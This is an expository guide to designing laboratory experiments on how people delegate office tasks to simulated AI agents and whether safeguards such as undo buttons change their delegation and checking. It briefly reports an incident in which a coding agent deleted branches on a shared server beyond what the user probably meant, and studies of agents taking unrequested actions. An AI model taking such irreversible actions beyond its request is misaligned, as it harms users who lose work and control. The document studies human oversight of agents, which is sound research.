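# Designing laboratory experiments on delegation to simulated AI agents

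## What the experiment is meant to find out

A delegation experiment with a simulated AI agent is a laboratory study of how people hand work to software that acts for them, and how the protections around that software change what they hand over. In a typical session, a participant at a mock office computer sees ten tasks, such as drafting a reply to a supplier, tidying a shared folder, paying an invoice and emailing a new price list to every customer. Some participants, chosen at random beforehand, have an undo button on their screens. The participant decides whether to do each task herself or give it to the agent, which makes a few mistakes that the experimenter planted. She reviews the results for as long as she likes, repairs the mistakes she finds, and earns a bonus that depends on how the work turned out. The experimenter then compares participants who had the button with those who faced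 the same tasks, agent and planted mistakes without it.

Here, an AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task by acting itself rather than only giving advice. The AI company Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people work with its Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Delegation means handing a task to the agent before seeing its result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that a person who delegates passes on authority and responsibility along with the work, and so has to judge a risk.

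A safeguard is any feature that prevents, catches or reverses harmful agent actions. Previews and approval prompts come before the agent acts, while undo comes afterwards. Some products also have an automatic blocker. Anthropic illustrates the need for a blocker with a case adapted from its own incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

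That deletion was also irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects, or only at a prohibitive cost. Tomašev and colleagues contrast irreversible actions, such as executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, with reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the tools available. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a commercial "rewind" function that restores files and databases after an agent has changed them, but a manager at the company that sells it warned that bank transfers are harder to reverse. Similarly, an undo button on an office computer can restore a deleted file but cannot retrieve a price list from customers' inboxes.

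Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk or less care because one feels protected. A driver who trusts the brakes, for example, may follow the car ahead more closely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises the older research, in which Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and Peltzman treated the behaviour as rational economics. A 2000 review by Hedlund found the effect in some contexts but not others, depending on how visible the protection is, how effective it seems, whether people have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. An undo button in plain view, offered to someone who wants to save time and picks the tasks herself, plausibly meets all four conditions. But nearly all of this research concerns injury and health, so its application to office software is a hypothesis that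 has to be tested.

### The causal question

If the same people faced the same tasks with and without a safeguard, what would they do differently, and how much harm would follow?

An undo button lets a participant restore a file that the agent wrongly deletes, so it reduces the harm from a task she would have delegated anyway, such as work on a shared folder. But it may also persuade her to delegate a customer email that she would otherwise have written herself, and undo cannot recall an email. She may also skim the folder instead of opening every file, and never notice a wrong deletion that she could have undone. Testing the button against a fixed list of known errors measures how well it restores files, but not how it changes what people delegate or how carefully they check the agent's work.

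The safeguard could raise or lower total harm. Extra delegation is not harmful in itself, since the agent may do the additional tasks well and the person presumably wanted an agent to save time. People may also compensate for the safeguard only a little, in which case it still leaves them better off, though by less than its designers expected. An approval prompt could make people more careful by reminding them that an action is risky. The experimenter therefore records the choice of tasks, the checking and the resulting harm separately before combining them in a formula.

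### Why usage logs leave the question open

Companies that run agents hold large records of real use, so they are an obvious source of evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures covering late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. Some come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) on its public programming interface. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Claude made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound.

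The 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of tasks with an irreversible step could be much larger. If each task took 50 calls and irreversible calls were spread at random, about a third of tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share. Anthropic could not count the tasks with an irreversible step because it had no reliable way to link calls on this interface into sessions.

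Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

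That may well be right, but other explanations fit the same curve. Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so newcomers start low whatever they would prefer, and part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. Those who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay. The user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the product kept changing. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found that about half of the variation in how often participants turned to an AI assistant was between people. A change in who uses an agent can therefore move the average a long way even if no individual changes their habits.

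The same difficulty is worse with safeguards, because users usually switch them on and off themselves. If people with a safeguard delegate riskier work, the safeguard may have emboldened them, or they may have turned it on because they already had risky work to do. Checking is no easier to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 42.1% of survey respondents said that they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. A log would show that they had reviewed less, but not which of these was the reason.

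Logs also record only the tasks people gave to the agent, not the ones they kept, so we can't use them to compute what share of the risky work a person was willing to hand over. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the task list and can therefore record both. The experimenter also assigns the safeguard at random instead of letting users choose whether to have it.

### Delegating a task and accepting a result

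People decide whether to rely on an AI before it acts or after seeing its answer, and a safeguard could affect either decision. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both in the same people, at trivia tournaments where 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents. In one phase of the game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer alone, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. The humans' only control was to mute it beforehand. In the other phase, the humans gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final one. The researchers call the muting choice "proactive delegation" (387 recorded decisions) and the final choice "deliberative adoption" (1,440 recorded decisions).

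Gor and colleagues report that players did well when they could see the AI's answer. They missed 3.7% of opportunities to take up a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.5% of cases. They did less well when they had to decide in advance whether to mute the AI. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came later than a player with perfect foresight would have chosen. No real player has such foresight, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They do show that players who judge visible answers well may still time their decisions badly when they have no answer to judge. Some teams also had reason to treat the two decisions differently, because a muted AI still offered suggestions in the other phase.

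In the office session, delegation is the participant's choice on the task list, and acceptance is her response to the agent's report. An undo button might lead her to hand over the invoice, or to approve the finished payment after a glance. An experimenter who recorded only the final state of the invoice could not tell which had happened. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace observing either decision. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) covers 392 trials in which participants could reject the AI's help, use it and verify, or delegate fully. They delegated fully in 12.2% of trials, and kept control in 79.3% of the trials where they rated their trust as high.

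### What the closest studies leave out

In most experiments on agents, researchers choose the tasks for the participant. The study closest to this one in its treatment of safeguards is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which compared three permission systems among 113 people without software backgrounds. One group approved every action, a second had an automated reviewer that passed some actions on to the user, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action). All three groups supervised the same scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

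The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of those 7 actions than the approve-everything group. Few unrequested actions ran because of the rules alone, since participants had approved 133 of the 148 that ran in the rule-writers' group at a prompt. Rule-writers approved 66.8% of such prompts, against 40.3% in the approve-everything group. This pattern could reflect risk compensation, with people checking less because they felt they had already set limits. The evidence for this is weak, though, because rule-writers saw prompts only for the types of action they had marked "ask", the systems differed in several ways at once, and Yan placed all further recruits in the rules group after an initial randomised phase. Participants also could not decline to delegate a task.

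Other recent studies share this last feature. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had participants complete six assigned programming tasks, some with planted defects, and *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave 20 computer science students set tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a test of an interface with rollback, even the request to undo came from the experimenter: in one task the agent sends a chat message, the experimenter asks for it back, and the interface has to report that a sent message is irreversible. Researchers can learn from such designs whether people catch errors and whether an interface behaves properly, but not whether people would have handed over the riskier task, because the researchers made that decision for them.

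Dizon and colleagues let participants who had an assistant choose whether to use it or carry out each of 16 office-style operations by hand. These participants used the assistant no less for deletions than for other operations. The researchers call this result inconclusive because they counted messages to the assistant and could not see how carefully people used it. They also did not vary any safeguard.

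Two experiments on algorithms that set prices or make predictions vary one protection, the ability to override or adjust the algorithm, and let people choose whether to delegate. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play firms in a market. More of them adopted a pricing algorithm when they could override its price in each round than when it set the price for the whole game. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked people to forecast bicycle rentals and to decide beforehand whether to rely on a model. Of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them.

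People hand over more when they keep some control, at least in these settings. Part of the gap in the pricing experiment may exist because delegation meant different things in the two conditions, since adopting an algorithm one can overrule every round is a smaller commitment than giving up the whole game. Both experiments also offered only one kind of task, so participants could not move on to a riskier one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine a randomly assigned safeguard with a free choice among agent tasks that differ in how reversible they are.

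### The parts of the experiment

The experimenter starts with a simulated agent whose behaviour can be controlled, so that differences between participants do not come from differences in the software. The instructions should make the agent believable and the payments should give participants something to lose, because otherwise they have little reason to check its work. The tasks must include both actions that undo can reverse and actions that it cannot. The experimenter then randomly assigns participants to safeguards and adds seeded errors, mistakes whose place, kind and correct remedy are known in advance, to the agent's work. The software records what each participant opens, how long the review takes and which errors the participant repairs. The experimenter must also choose between comparing different people under different safeguards and comparing the same people under several, in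 which case an early mistake by the agent may affect how they behave afterwards. Finally, the experimenter uses the delegation choices, the checks and the missed errors to estimate how much harm the safeguard prevented and how much of that benefit was lost because people delegated riskier tasks or checked less.

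## Building the simulated agent

Researchers often simulate an agent because real agents vary from one run to the next. In an experiment on whether an undo button affects delegation, for example, participants with the button might delegate more only because their agent happened to work faster or make fewer mistakes. To simulate an agent, a hidden person can produce its actions, software can follow a fixed script, or participants can watch a recording of a real agent. The experimenter can also let a real model act inside a closed environment, such as a copy of an office computer with no outside connection, but this gives less control over the agent's behavior.

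### A live hidden operator

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person produces behaviour that participants believe comes from a machine. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which a man behind a screen pretends to be a great wizard. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace the term to J. F. Kelley, who reported in 1983 on a calendar program in which a person did the language processing. In the same year, Gould and colleagues reported on a "listening typewriter" that was really a human typist taking dictation. Their software replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of X's, so that the typist would not appear to understand more than the planned machine would.

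In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a study from Apple, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. They recruited 20 employees of a large technology company, including engineers, designers and product managers. All had used such agents, read about them or watched demonstrations. Each participant and the researcher sat in separate rooms and communicated over a video call.

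The participant typed a request in ordinary language into a mock chat window. The researcher carried it out by mouse and keyboard while the participant watched the cursor move across the web page, then pressed a shortcut key to post a "task completed" message in the chat. An interrupt button let the participant stop the agent at any time. Participants first tried the agent on a timer website, then thought aloud as they worked through the tasks and discussed each one afterwards.

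Ten participants booked accommodation on Airbnb's website and ten shopped on Apple's. Cheng and colleagues planned six kinds of task:

- an ambiguous request, such as a trip to "Springfield", when several towns have that name;
- a request that the agent carried out correctly;
- a navigation loop, in which the agent searched endlessly for a waterfront option or a yellow iPad mini that it could not find;
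- a wrong selection, such as the wrong dates or the wrong warranty;
- a purchase, in which the agent was to pay for the reservation;
- a message to another person, in which the agent opened a chat with customer service.

In the main text, each participant has six tasks, but the appendix lists only five per website. Only the rental version includes the payment, and only the shopping version includes the customer-service chat.

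Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they usually wanted to give a new command afterward. One wanted to tell the agent to forget about yellow and move on. Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before irreversible steps, such as a purchase they could not cancel. They were less willing to let the agent act alone when the stakes were higher. One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums. Participants also doubted that they would watch an agent closely in everyday use, because having to watch it would mean saving little time, and some pointed out that an interrupt button is little help to someone who is not looking.

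Cheng and colleagues coded 612 participant quotations to test a list of 21 design topics, such as error recovery and previews of the next step, and found no new topics. The study was not designed to show whether a safeguard changes behaviour. All participants had the interrupt button, and none chose their own tasks. They probably also watched more closely than they would at work, because they were thinking aloud to a researcher on a call. The set-up is still a good model for a delegation experiment because participants can ask for anything in their own words and get a sensible response.

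The paper does not report how the researcher trained, how long responses took or whether the loops were similar across sessions. These details matter little in an interview study, but they are very important when comparing safeguards because operators change over time. They get faster with practice, tire, or become more generous with vague requests. If the experimenter ran all the undo sessions in the first week and the others in the second, a change in the operator would look like an effect of the undo button. Random assignment within each day prevents this, though changes in the operator still add noise.

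In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2015), 20 designers and researchers described their experiences with the Wizard of Oz method. Nine named delays caused by the operator as a challenge, seven named consistency, and seven named keeping the operator hidden. Pettersson and Wik describe experiments by Li (2012), who found that consistency depended on the interaction plan, the operator's control screen, how the operator interpreted participants' actions, and whether the operator changed.

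Published studies have often said little about how they trained the human operator behind the simulated agent or measured the operator's errors. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. In 90.7% of them, the researchers limited what the operator could produce, for example with a list of permitted phrases. Only 11% limited which of the participant's words and actions the operator could take into account. Few reported training the operator beforehand (5.4%) or measuring operator error (3.7%, or two studies). Some teams may have trained their operators without mentioning it, and the review is old and concerns robots.

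The gap between 90.7% and 11% points to a risk in simulating an office agent. Two operators with the same list of replies can still produce different agents. If a participant asks them to "sort out the folder", one may start deleting duplicates while the other asks what the participant means.

Riek proposes 23 questions that a report on such a study should answer, and Pettersson and Wik reproduce them:

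- **The robot:** how many there were and of what kind, what they could do, which parts the operator controlled, and what the researchers' hypotheses about them were.
- **The participants:** how many took part, who they were and how the researchers found them, what instructions they received, what the researchers predicted about their behaviour, what they expected of the robot before and after, and whether the simulation convinced them.
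- **The operator:** how many people played the part, who they were, whether they knew the hypothesis, how they trained, how the researchers controlled what they produced and what they recognised, and how the researchers handled accidental and deliberate errors.
- **The study as a whole:** where it took place, what stayed constant in the surroundings, which scenarios it used, whether it belonged to a repeated design process, and whether the paper discusses the limits of the method.

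Nearly all of these also apply if "robot" is replaced with "agent". In a safeguard experiment, the operator should also not know which safeguard the participant has. An operator who can see the undo button and expects it to make people careless may unintentionally treat participants who have it differently.

### A fixed script

A script can replace the hidden person. The participant picks a task or types a request, and software plays out a series of actions written in advance. Yan's comparison of permission systems used this approach, with every participant supervising the same 18 actions. The software can log the exact time of every click and every agent step, and many people can take part at once.

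*OpenWoZ* (Hoffman, 2016) describes a control system for robots that offers a convenient way to write such a script. An "event" is a single action, a "sequence" is a list of events with a time attached to each, and a "trigger" starts either one. For instance, when someone says "yo", the robot starts to wave at once and says hello half a second later. In the office session, the trigger could be a request to tidy the shared folder. The agent would open the folder after 2 seconds, list the duplicate files after 5 and delete them after 9.

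A script fails when the participant asks for something its author did not foresee. Suppose she types "pay the invoice, but only the half that is due now", and the agent pays all of it. She has now seen a mistake that the experimenter did not plant, and she may delegate less for the rest of the session. The author also has to script what happens when the participant interrupts. If a task has six steps and the participant has four controls (stop, undo, edit and ask a question), there are 24 cases to script, or 240 for ten such tasks. General rules, such as "stop always freezes the current step", cover most of them.

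The simplest remedy is to limit what participants can ask. They might choose a request card and fill in a blank, such as the amount to pay. This limit does little harm if the experiment is about which tasks people hand over, but it would ruin a study of how they word their instructions.

### A recording of a real agent

A recording shows every participant the same behavior from a real agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people supervise recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The agent worked on 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users. For example, one site had a consent box already ticked, and another quietly added an extra item to the shopping basket.

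Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent on the other eight, in sessions of about an hour over Zoom. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and conditions and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. They used recordings of the agent to avoid long waits and differences between runs. Participants saw the agent's plan in text on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. They could pause the video, as if the agent had asked for confirmation. They let it run to show approval or skipped it to show disagreement.

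People avoided the dark patterns more often when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, with average avoidance rates of 85% and 72% across the 16 tasks. For settings that were harmful by default, the rate rose from 33.3% to 80%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, a tie in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person shifts a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

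Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When the researchers ran OpenAI's agent unsupervised, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could avoid those 11 by letting the video play. More than 90% of participants avoided each of them. In the other five tasks, where the person had to decide, an average of 54% avoided the pattern with supervision and 33% without.

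Participants also did not always know what they had avoided. They often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of their answers after supervising the agent, compared with 59% after working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed the information on the page about the others.

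A recording's main weakness is that it cannot react to the participant. Someone who wants the agent to untick a box and carry on can only skip the task, so skipping could mean "this is wrong", "I would rather do it myself" or "I am bored". Letting the video run is just as ambiguous, because the participant may approve or may have stopped paying attention. To reduce the problem, an experimenter can freeze the video before each important action until the participant clicks "approve" or "stop", and prepare a different clip to follow each answer.

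When participants watch a video of an agent tidying a folder, the software logs each pause and skip and where in the video it occurred. Participants don't type their own requests, because the recorded agent is already following someone else's. If they are going to check the tidied folder afterwards, the experimenter has to put it on their computers in the state the agent left it, because playing the video doesn't change any files.

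### A real model in a closed environment

The fourth option is to let the participant type any request and have a real model carry it out in an environment where it can do no harm. Tang and colleagues built such an environment for the first part of their study and ran six agents on the 16 mock websites with fictional personal details. An office version would need a mailbox, a file system and a payment page that look real but connect to nothing outside. The software would log the request, every action, the exact model version and the state of the files before and after. It could also save the model's stated reasons, although Tang and colleagues warn that these may be rationalisations.

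A model's randomness makes it hard to show every participant the same behaviour. If the model follows the intended path 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, independently, only about 35% of participants will see the intended behaviour throughout (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Fixing the model version and its randomness setting helps, but a request in different words can still lead to a different run. Companies also update their agents, so an agent from a commercial service may change during the study.

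A real model also makes mistakes. On the website with the harmful default setting, four of the six agents left the setting unchanged and two stopped to ask the user. Such errors are realistic, but the experimenter does not know in advance where they will occur and has to inspect every run to find them. Some participants will encounter several errors and others none, which makes it harder to tell who checked carefully and who was lucky.

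### Choosing between them

| Way of running the agent | Control over behaviour | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live hidden operator | Moderate; depends on rules and training | High; can respond to free requests | A trained person in every session | Low without strict rules |
| Fixed script | High | Moderate; limited requests | Much writing beforehand, little per session | High |
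| Recording | High, but only over what participants see | Real behaviour, little interaction | Low | High |
| Real model, closed environment | Low | High | Building the environment and inspecting every run | Low |

For an experiment on safeguards, control and repeatability matter most, which favours a script. To make the script more realistic, the experimenter can first run a real agent on the tasks and copy its steps, pace and phrasing. If participants need to type freely, a hidden operator can assign each request to one of a few categories, and the software does everything else. One person interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues recommended a similar division, in which the operator has one well-defined job and the system simulates errors and delays.

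This division also makes it easier to hide the safeguard from the operator. The software handles undo, approval prompts and blocked actions, so the operator's screen needs to show only the typed request and the list of categories. The drawback is that the operator cannot improvise, so some unusual requests will get a less helpful answer than a real agent would give.

### Wording and unexpected requests

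Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, filmed themselves running a study with 21 participants and a robot vacuum cleaner. A researcher posing as an observer in the same room steered the robot from a tablet and sent its replies from a laptop, while participants believed that it obeyed their spoken commands. The researcher could choose from ready-made replies, some with a gap for a typed word, such as "Ok, I will clean [zone] now". This kept the wording consistent while the robot still seemed to respond to what participants said.

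No script covered everything participants said. One participant told the robot to "move" forward, a word the researchers had not planned to accept. They decided on the spot to allow it, wrote the decision on a sticky note and followed it from then on. Another participant stopped the robot and said they were going to direct it to a new area to clean. The operator answered "Sorry, I don't understand your request", although the rules said to ask "Where should I clean?" when a request to clean didn't name a place. Porcheron and colleagues say that one could class this as an operator error, but the participant's sentence was ambiguous and the operator had about a second to decide.

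Adding rules along the way suits a study that collects the words people use. In a comparison of safeguards, it means that later participants meet a slightly different agent. The experimenter should therefore use pilot sessions to find the surprises and then freeze the rules. For the office agent, five might be enough:

1. If the request matches a task on the list, start that task.
2. If a necessary detail is missing, ask the fixed question for that detail.
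3. If the request could mean two things, ask the participant to choose between them.
4. If the request changes a task already under way, stop at the current step and show the participant the item to edit.
5. If the request fits none of these, reply "I can't do that in this workspace" and leave the task to the participant.

These rules govern how operators interpret requests as well as how they respond. Operators can practise on requests from the pilot sessions until their choices match an agreed answer key, for instance on at least 95 out of 100. Two operators who pass should treat most participants the same way.

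After the study, a second person who does not know the participants' conditions can categorise the same requests from the log. If this person finds 6 operator errors among 400 requests from the undo group (1.5%) and 18 among 400 from the group without undo (4.5%), the second group used a less reliable agent and might have delegated less for that reason. Without this check, the experimenter would probably attribute the difference in delegation to the undo button.

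### Response delays

Delegating to a slow agent is less attractive. If a task takes three minutes by hand, and the agent needs 30 seconds plus another 30 for checking, delegation saves two minutes. If the agent needs two and a half minutes, delegation saves no time unless the participant can do something else while waiting. The agent's speed therefore has to be the same under every safeguard, and the experimenter has to decide whether participants may work on other tasks while they wait.

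Evidence on whether delays alter behaviour is mixed. Pettersson and Wik describe an experiment by Robins and colleagues (2008) in which children played a rhythm for a robot to repeat. When the robot responded late, the children drummed for longer on average, though the effect was significant only when the robot also used facial expressions and gestures. In another, by Skantze and Hjalmarsson (2010), people found a faster speech system more polite and efficient, but their utterance lengths and response times did not change significantly. Neither experiment involved delegation, so holding delays constant is safer than assuming they do not matter.

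A live operator cannot answer after exactly the same interval each time, but software can hold the answer back. If the operator needs *t* seconds to categorise a request and the experimenter sets a waiting time of *D* seconds, the agent starts after whichever is longer:

start time = max(*t*, *D*)

Suppose the operator finishes within 6 seconds for 95% of pilot requests. If the start delay *D* is set at 8 seconds, the agent starts after exactly 8 seconds in at least 95% of cases, and the software flags any late starts. Each step after that has a fixed duration. Durations can differ between tasks, since an agent that took as long to process one email as a whole folder would look odd, but they should be the same for all participants.

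Steps can also go by too fast for participants to follow. Eight of the people who supervised OpenAI's agent described switching between the plan and the actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. If the agent displays a deletion for only half a second, a participant who fails to stop it may have been careful but too slow. Pilot sessions can show how long people need to read each step.

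The operator also needs to know what the participant is doing. Schlögl and colleagues observed an operator who thought something had gone wrong and sent extra messages while the participant was still reading the previous one. A "still reading" or "typing" indicator on the operator's screen would help, and so would a rule that the agent never speaks first while it is waiting.

### One task as a state table

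A state table lists every situation the agent can be in, what it does there and what the participant can do about it. The table below covers the request "Email the new price list to all customers" in a session that compares no safeguard, an approval prompt and an undo button.

| State | What the agent does | What the software logs | What the participant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Waiting | Nothing | Text of the request, its category, time | Type the request, or do the task by hand |
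| 1. Starting (8 seconds) | Replies "I'll email the new price list to all customers" | Task number, start time, late starts | Stop (go to 6) |
| 2. Choosing recipients (6 seconds) | Opens the customer list and selects 48 addresses | Addresses selected | Stop (go to 6) |
| 3. Writing (10 seconds) | Drafts the email and attaches a file | Draft text, file name | Stop (go to 6); with undo, delete the draft (go to 6) |
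| 4. Ready to send | Shows the draft for 5 seconds; with the approval prompt, then asks "Send to 48 customers?" and waits | Time on screen, files opened, answer to the prompt, seconds before answering | Stop (go to 6); with the prompt, approve (go to 5) or refuse (go to 6); with undo, delete the draft (go to 6) |
| 5. Sent | Reports "Sent to 48 customers" | Time sent, files opened, seconds spent on each, any undo attempt | Check the sent email, write a correction, accept the result; with undo, press the button and read "I can't recall a sent email" |
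| 6. Stopped | Replies "Stopped. What should I do next?" | State in which the agent stopped, later edits | Edit the recipients or the draft and resume, type a new request, or finish by hand |

The file in state 3 depends on the schedule of seeded errors. Usually the agent attaches the new price list, but on some runs it attaches last year's. Its messages are the same either way, so the participant can discover the mistake only by opening the attachment. If she opens it in state 4, she can still stop the agent, but in state 5 she can only send 48 customers a correction.

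Free requests fit into the same table. If the participant types "leave out the customers in France" while the agent is drafting, the operator follows the fourth rule and marks this as a change to the recipients. The agent stops and displays the customer list, and the participant unticks the names herself. She gets what she asked for, and the script's author does not have to foresee every possible group of customers.

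In state 4, the agent shows every participant the draft for 5 seconds, then waits for an answer only in the approval group. The participant determines how long this wait lasts, and the wait is part of the safeguard's effect, so the software records it separately from the agent's working time.

Before the first real session, a tester can work through every row under each safeguard, giving the same answers each time, and compare the logs. The logs should match to the second, except for the entries for the safeguard itself. Any other difference means that the groups would interact with different agents, and random assignment of participants cannot correct for that.

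## What participants are told, believe and can lose

The experiment depends on participants believing that the agent is a machine, that its actions have consequences and that their safeguard, such as an undo button, works. A participant who suspects that a person is controlling the agent may give it a vague request that she would not give to software. If nothing depends on the result, she may delegate everything to finish early. If she doubts that the undo button restores files, she will behave much like someone without one, and the experimenter will underestimate the button's effect.

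The experimenter can make the last two beliefs true. She can tell participants that the customers are fictional but that a participant who sends them the wrong price list loses $3 of her bonus. She can also let participants try the undo button on a practice file and see the file restored. The instructions should state that undo cannot recall a sent email. Otherwise some participants will delegate the email because they wrongly believe it can be undone, which would look like risk compensation. Only a study of safeguards that are announced but do not work would have to mislead participants about this.

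### Describing the agent

A scripted agent is software, so the experimenter can truthfully call it "an automated agent that sometimes makes mistakes". Calling it "AI" is more doubtful, since a fixed script doesn't run a model. If the script copies a real AI agent's steps, the experimenter can tell participants that its actions are modelled on those of a real AI agent.

No such sentence is available for a hidden operator. Cheng and colleagues told participants that they had developed a basic browser agent, and revealed the researcher's role at the end. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) told 179 people that they would chat with autonomous customer-service agents, but student workers wrote the replies. An experimenter could admit that "a member of staff helps the agent to understand your requests", but participants might then trust the agent as they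 would trust a colleague. The same problem arises even if the operator only sorts requests into categories, which is a reason to prefer request cards.

Experimenters also deceive participants if they misdescribe a script. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, a confederate played recorded messages in a robotic voice. The researchers told participants that an autonomous AI system was independently analysing the same material, although no system was doing so. The recordings gave the researchers precise control over what participants heard and when.

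### The dispute over deception

Psychologists may deceive participants only if effective alternatives are not feasible, according to the summary of the American Psychological Association's ethics code in *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026). They must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The argument for allowing deception is that people who know exactly what a study measures may behave differently. The association has been revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, lists a session on the current draft.

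Experimental economists largely reject deception, and their leading journal does not consider papers that use it. Vernon Smith, who helped establish the rule, said his real reason was that deception is immoral. Economists also worry that participants who suspect a trick will respond to the trick they imagine instead of the payments on offer. Gneezy finds the strongest argument to be that participants deceived by one researcher may distrust the next, which harms people who had no part in the decision to deceive.

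The evidence for this spillover is mixed. Gneezy describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), who deceived some participants, told them so and invited them to a later study. Significantly fewer of them came back, and many who did behaved differently. A 2002 review by Ortmann and Hertwig found that deception makes people suspicious but found little evidence that it damages other researchers' reputations. The Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes research with more than 600 participants in which past deception did not predict suspicion. These results may be compatible, because a study will find little distrust if the people who mind deception most stay away.

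Economists accept some omissions. Gneezy separates lying from deception with the example of a 58-year-old man who says that his age is closer to 50 than to 40. He has told the truth, but a stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties. Most economists think that a researcher may keep the hypothesis private. They are stricter about who or what the participant is dealing with. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, published by the USC Schaeffer Center and written by one of the researchers involved, describes a survey of 788 experimental economists, who considered the use of confederates or bots among the most deceptive practices. They would therefore probably object to letting participants assume that a hidden person is software, even if the experimenter never says so.

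Gneezy proposes keeping the strict rule against deception in physical laboratories and weighing deception's harms against its benefits online, where participants already encounter deceptive studies from other fields. Outright lies would remain forbidden in both settings. Experimenters could therefore use a script if they described it accurately, but they could not tell participants that a hidden human operator was a machine.

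The planted errors are harder to classify, because participants will probably assume they are accidental. Eckel and Wilson (2007) avoided a similar problem by telling participants that some of their opponents were simulated and paying them only for games against real ones. An office experiment could likewise announce that some of the agent's mistakes are deliberate, but this would probably make participants more watchful than they would be at work. The researchers could instead say that they chose tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, which is true and reveals less.

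### Consent and debriefing

The consent form can say that the study concerns how people work with an automated agent, that the software records clicks and timings, how much participants can earn or lose, and that the researchers will explain some details at the end. It need not mention that other participants have different safeguards.

At the end, the experimenter explains which mistakes were planted and why. This matters most to people who lost money on them and may feel foolish. Labat and colleagues had concealed both the human operators and the researchers' interest in participants' emotions. They revealed both in a second information letter, and participants then had seven days to withdraw their data. The experimenter should report withdrawals for each safeguard, since it can bias the comparison if people who lost money withdraw more often in one group than in another.

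Online participants can close the window before they reach the debriefing. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* cites a 2006 review in which 17% of web-based studies had used deception, and half of those gave no information about debriefing. Researchers can debrief people who leave early by messaging them through the recruitment platform.

### Checking what participants believed

The best time to ask is after the last task and before the debriefing. A question halfway through, such as "Do you think a person controls the agent?", could plant the suspicion it is meant to measure. On-screen questions are preferable to an interview, because some people will not tell a researcher to their face that they saw through the study. They can go from general to specific:

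1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the agent seem unusual?
3. How do you think the agent produced its actions?
4. What did you expect to happen to your pay if it made a mistake?
5. Which of its actions could you have reversed?

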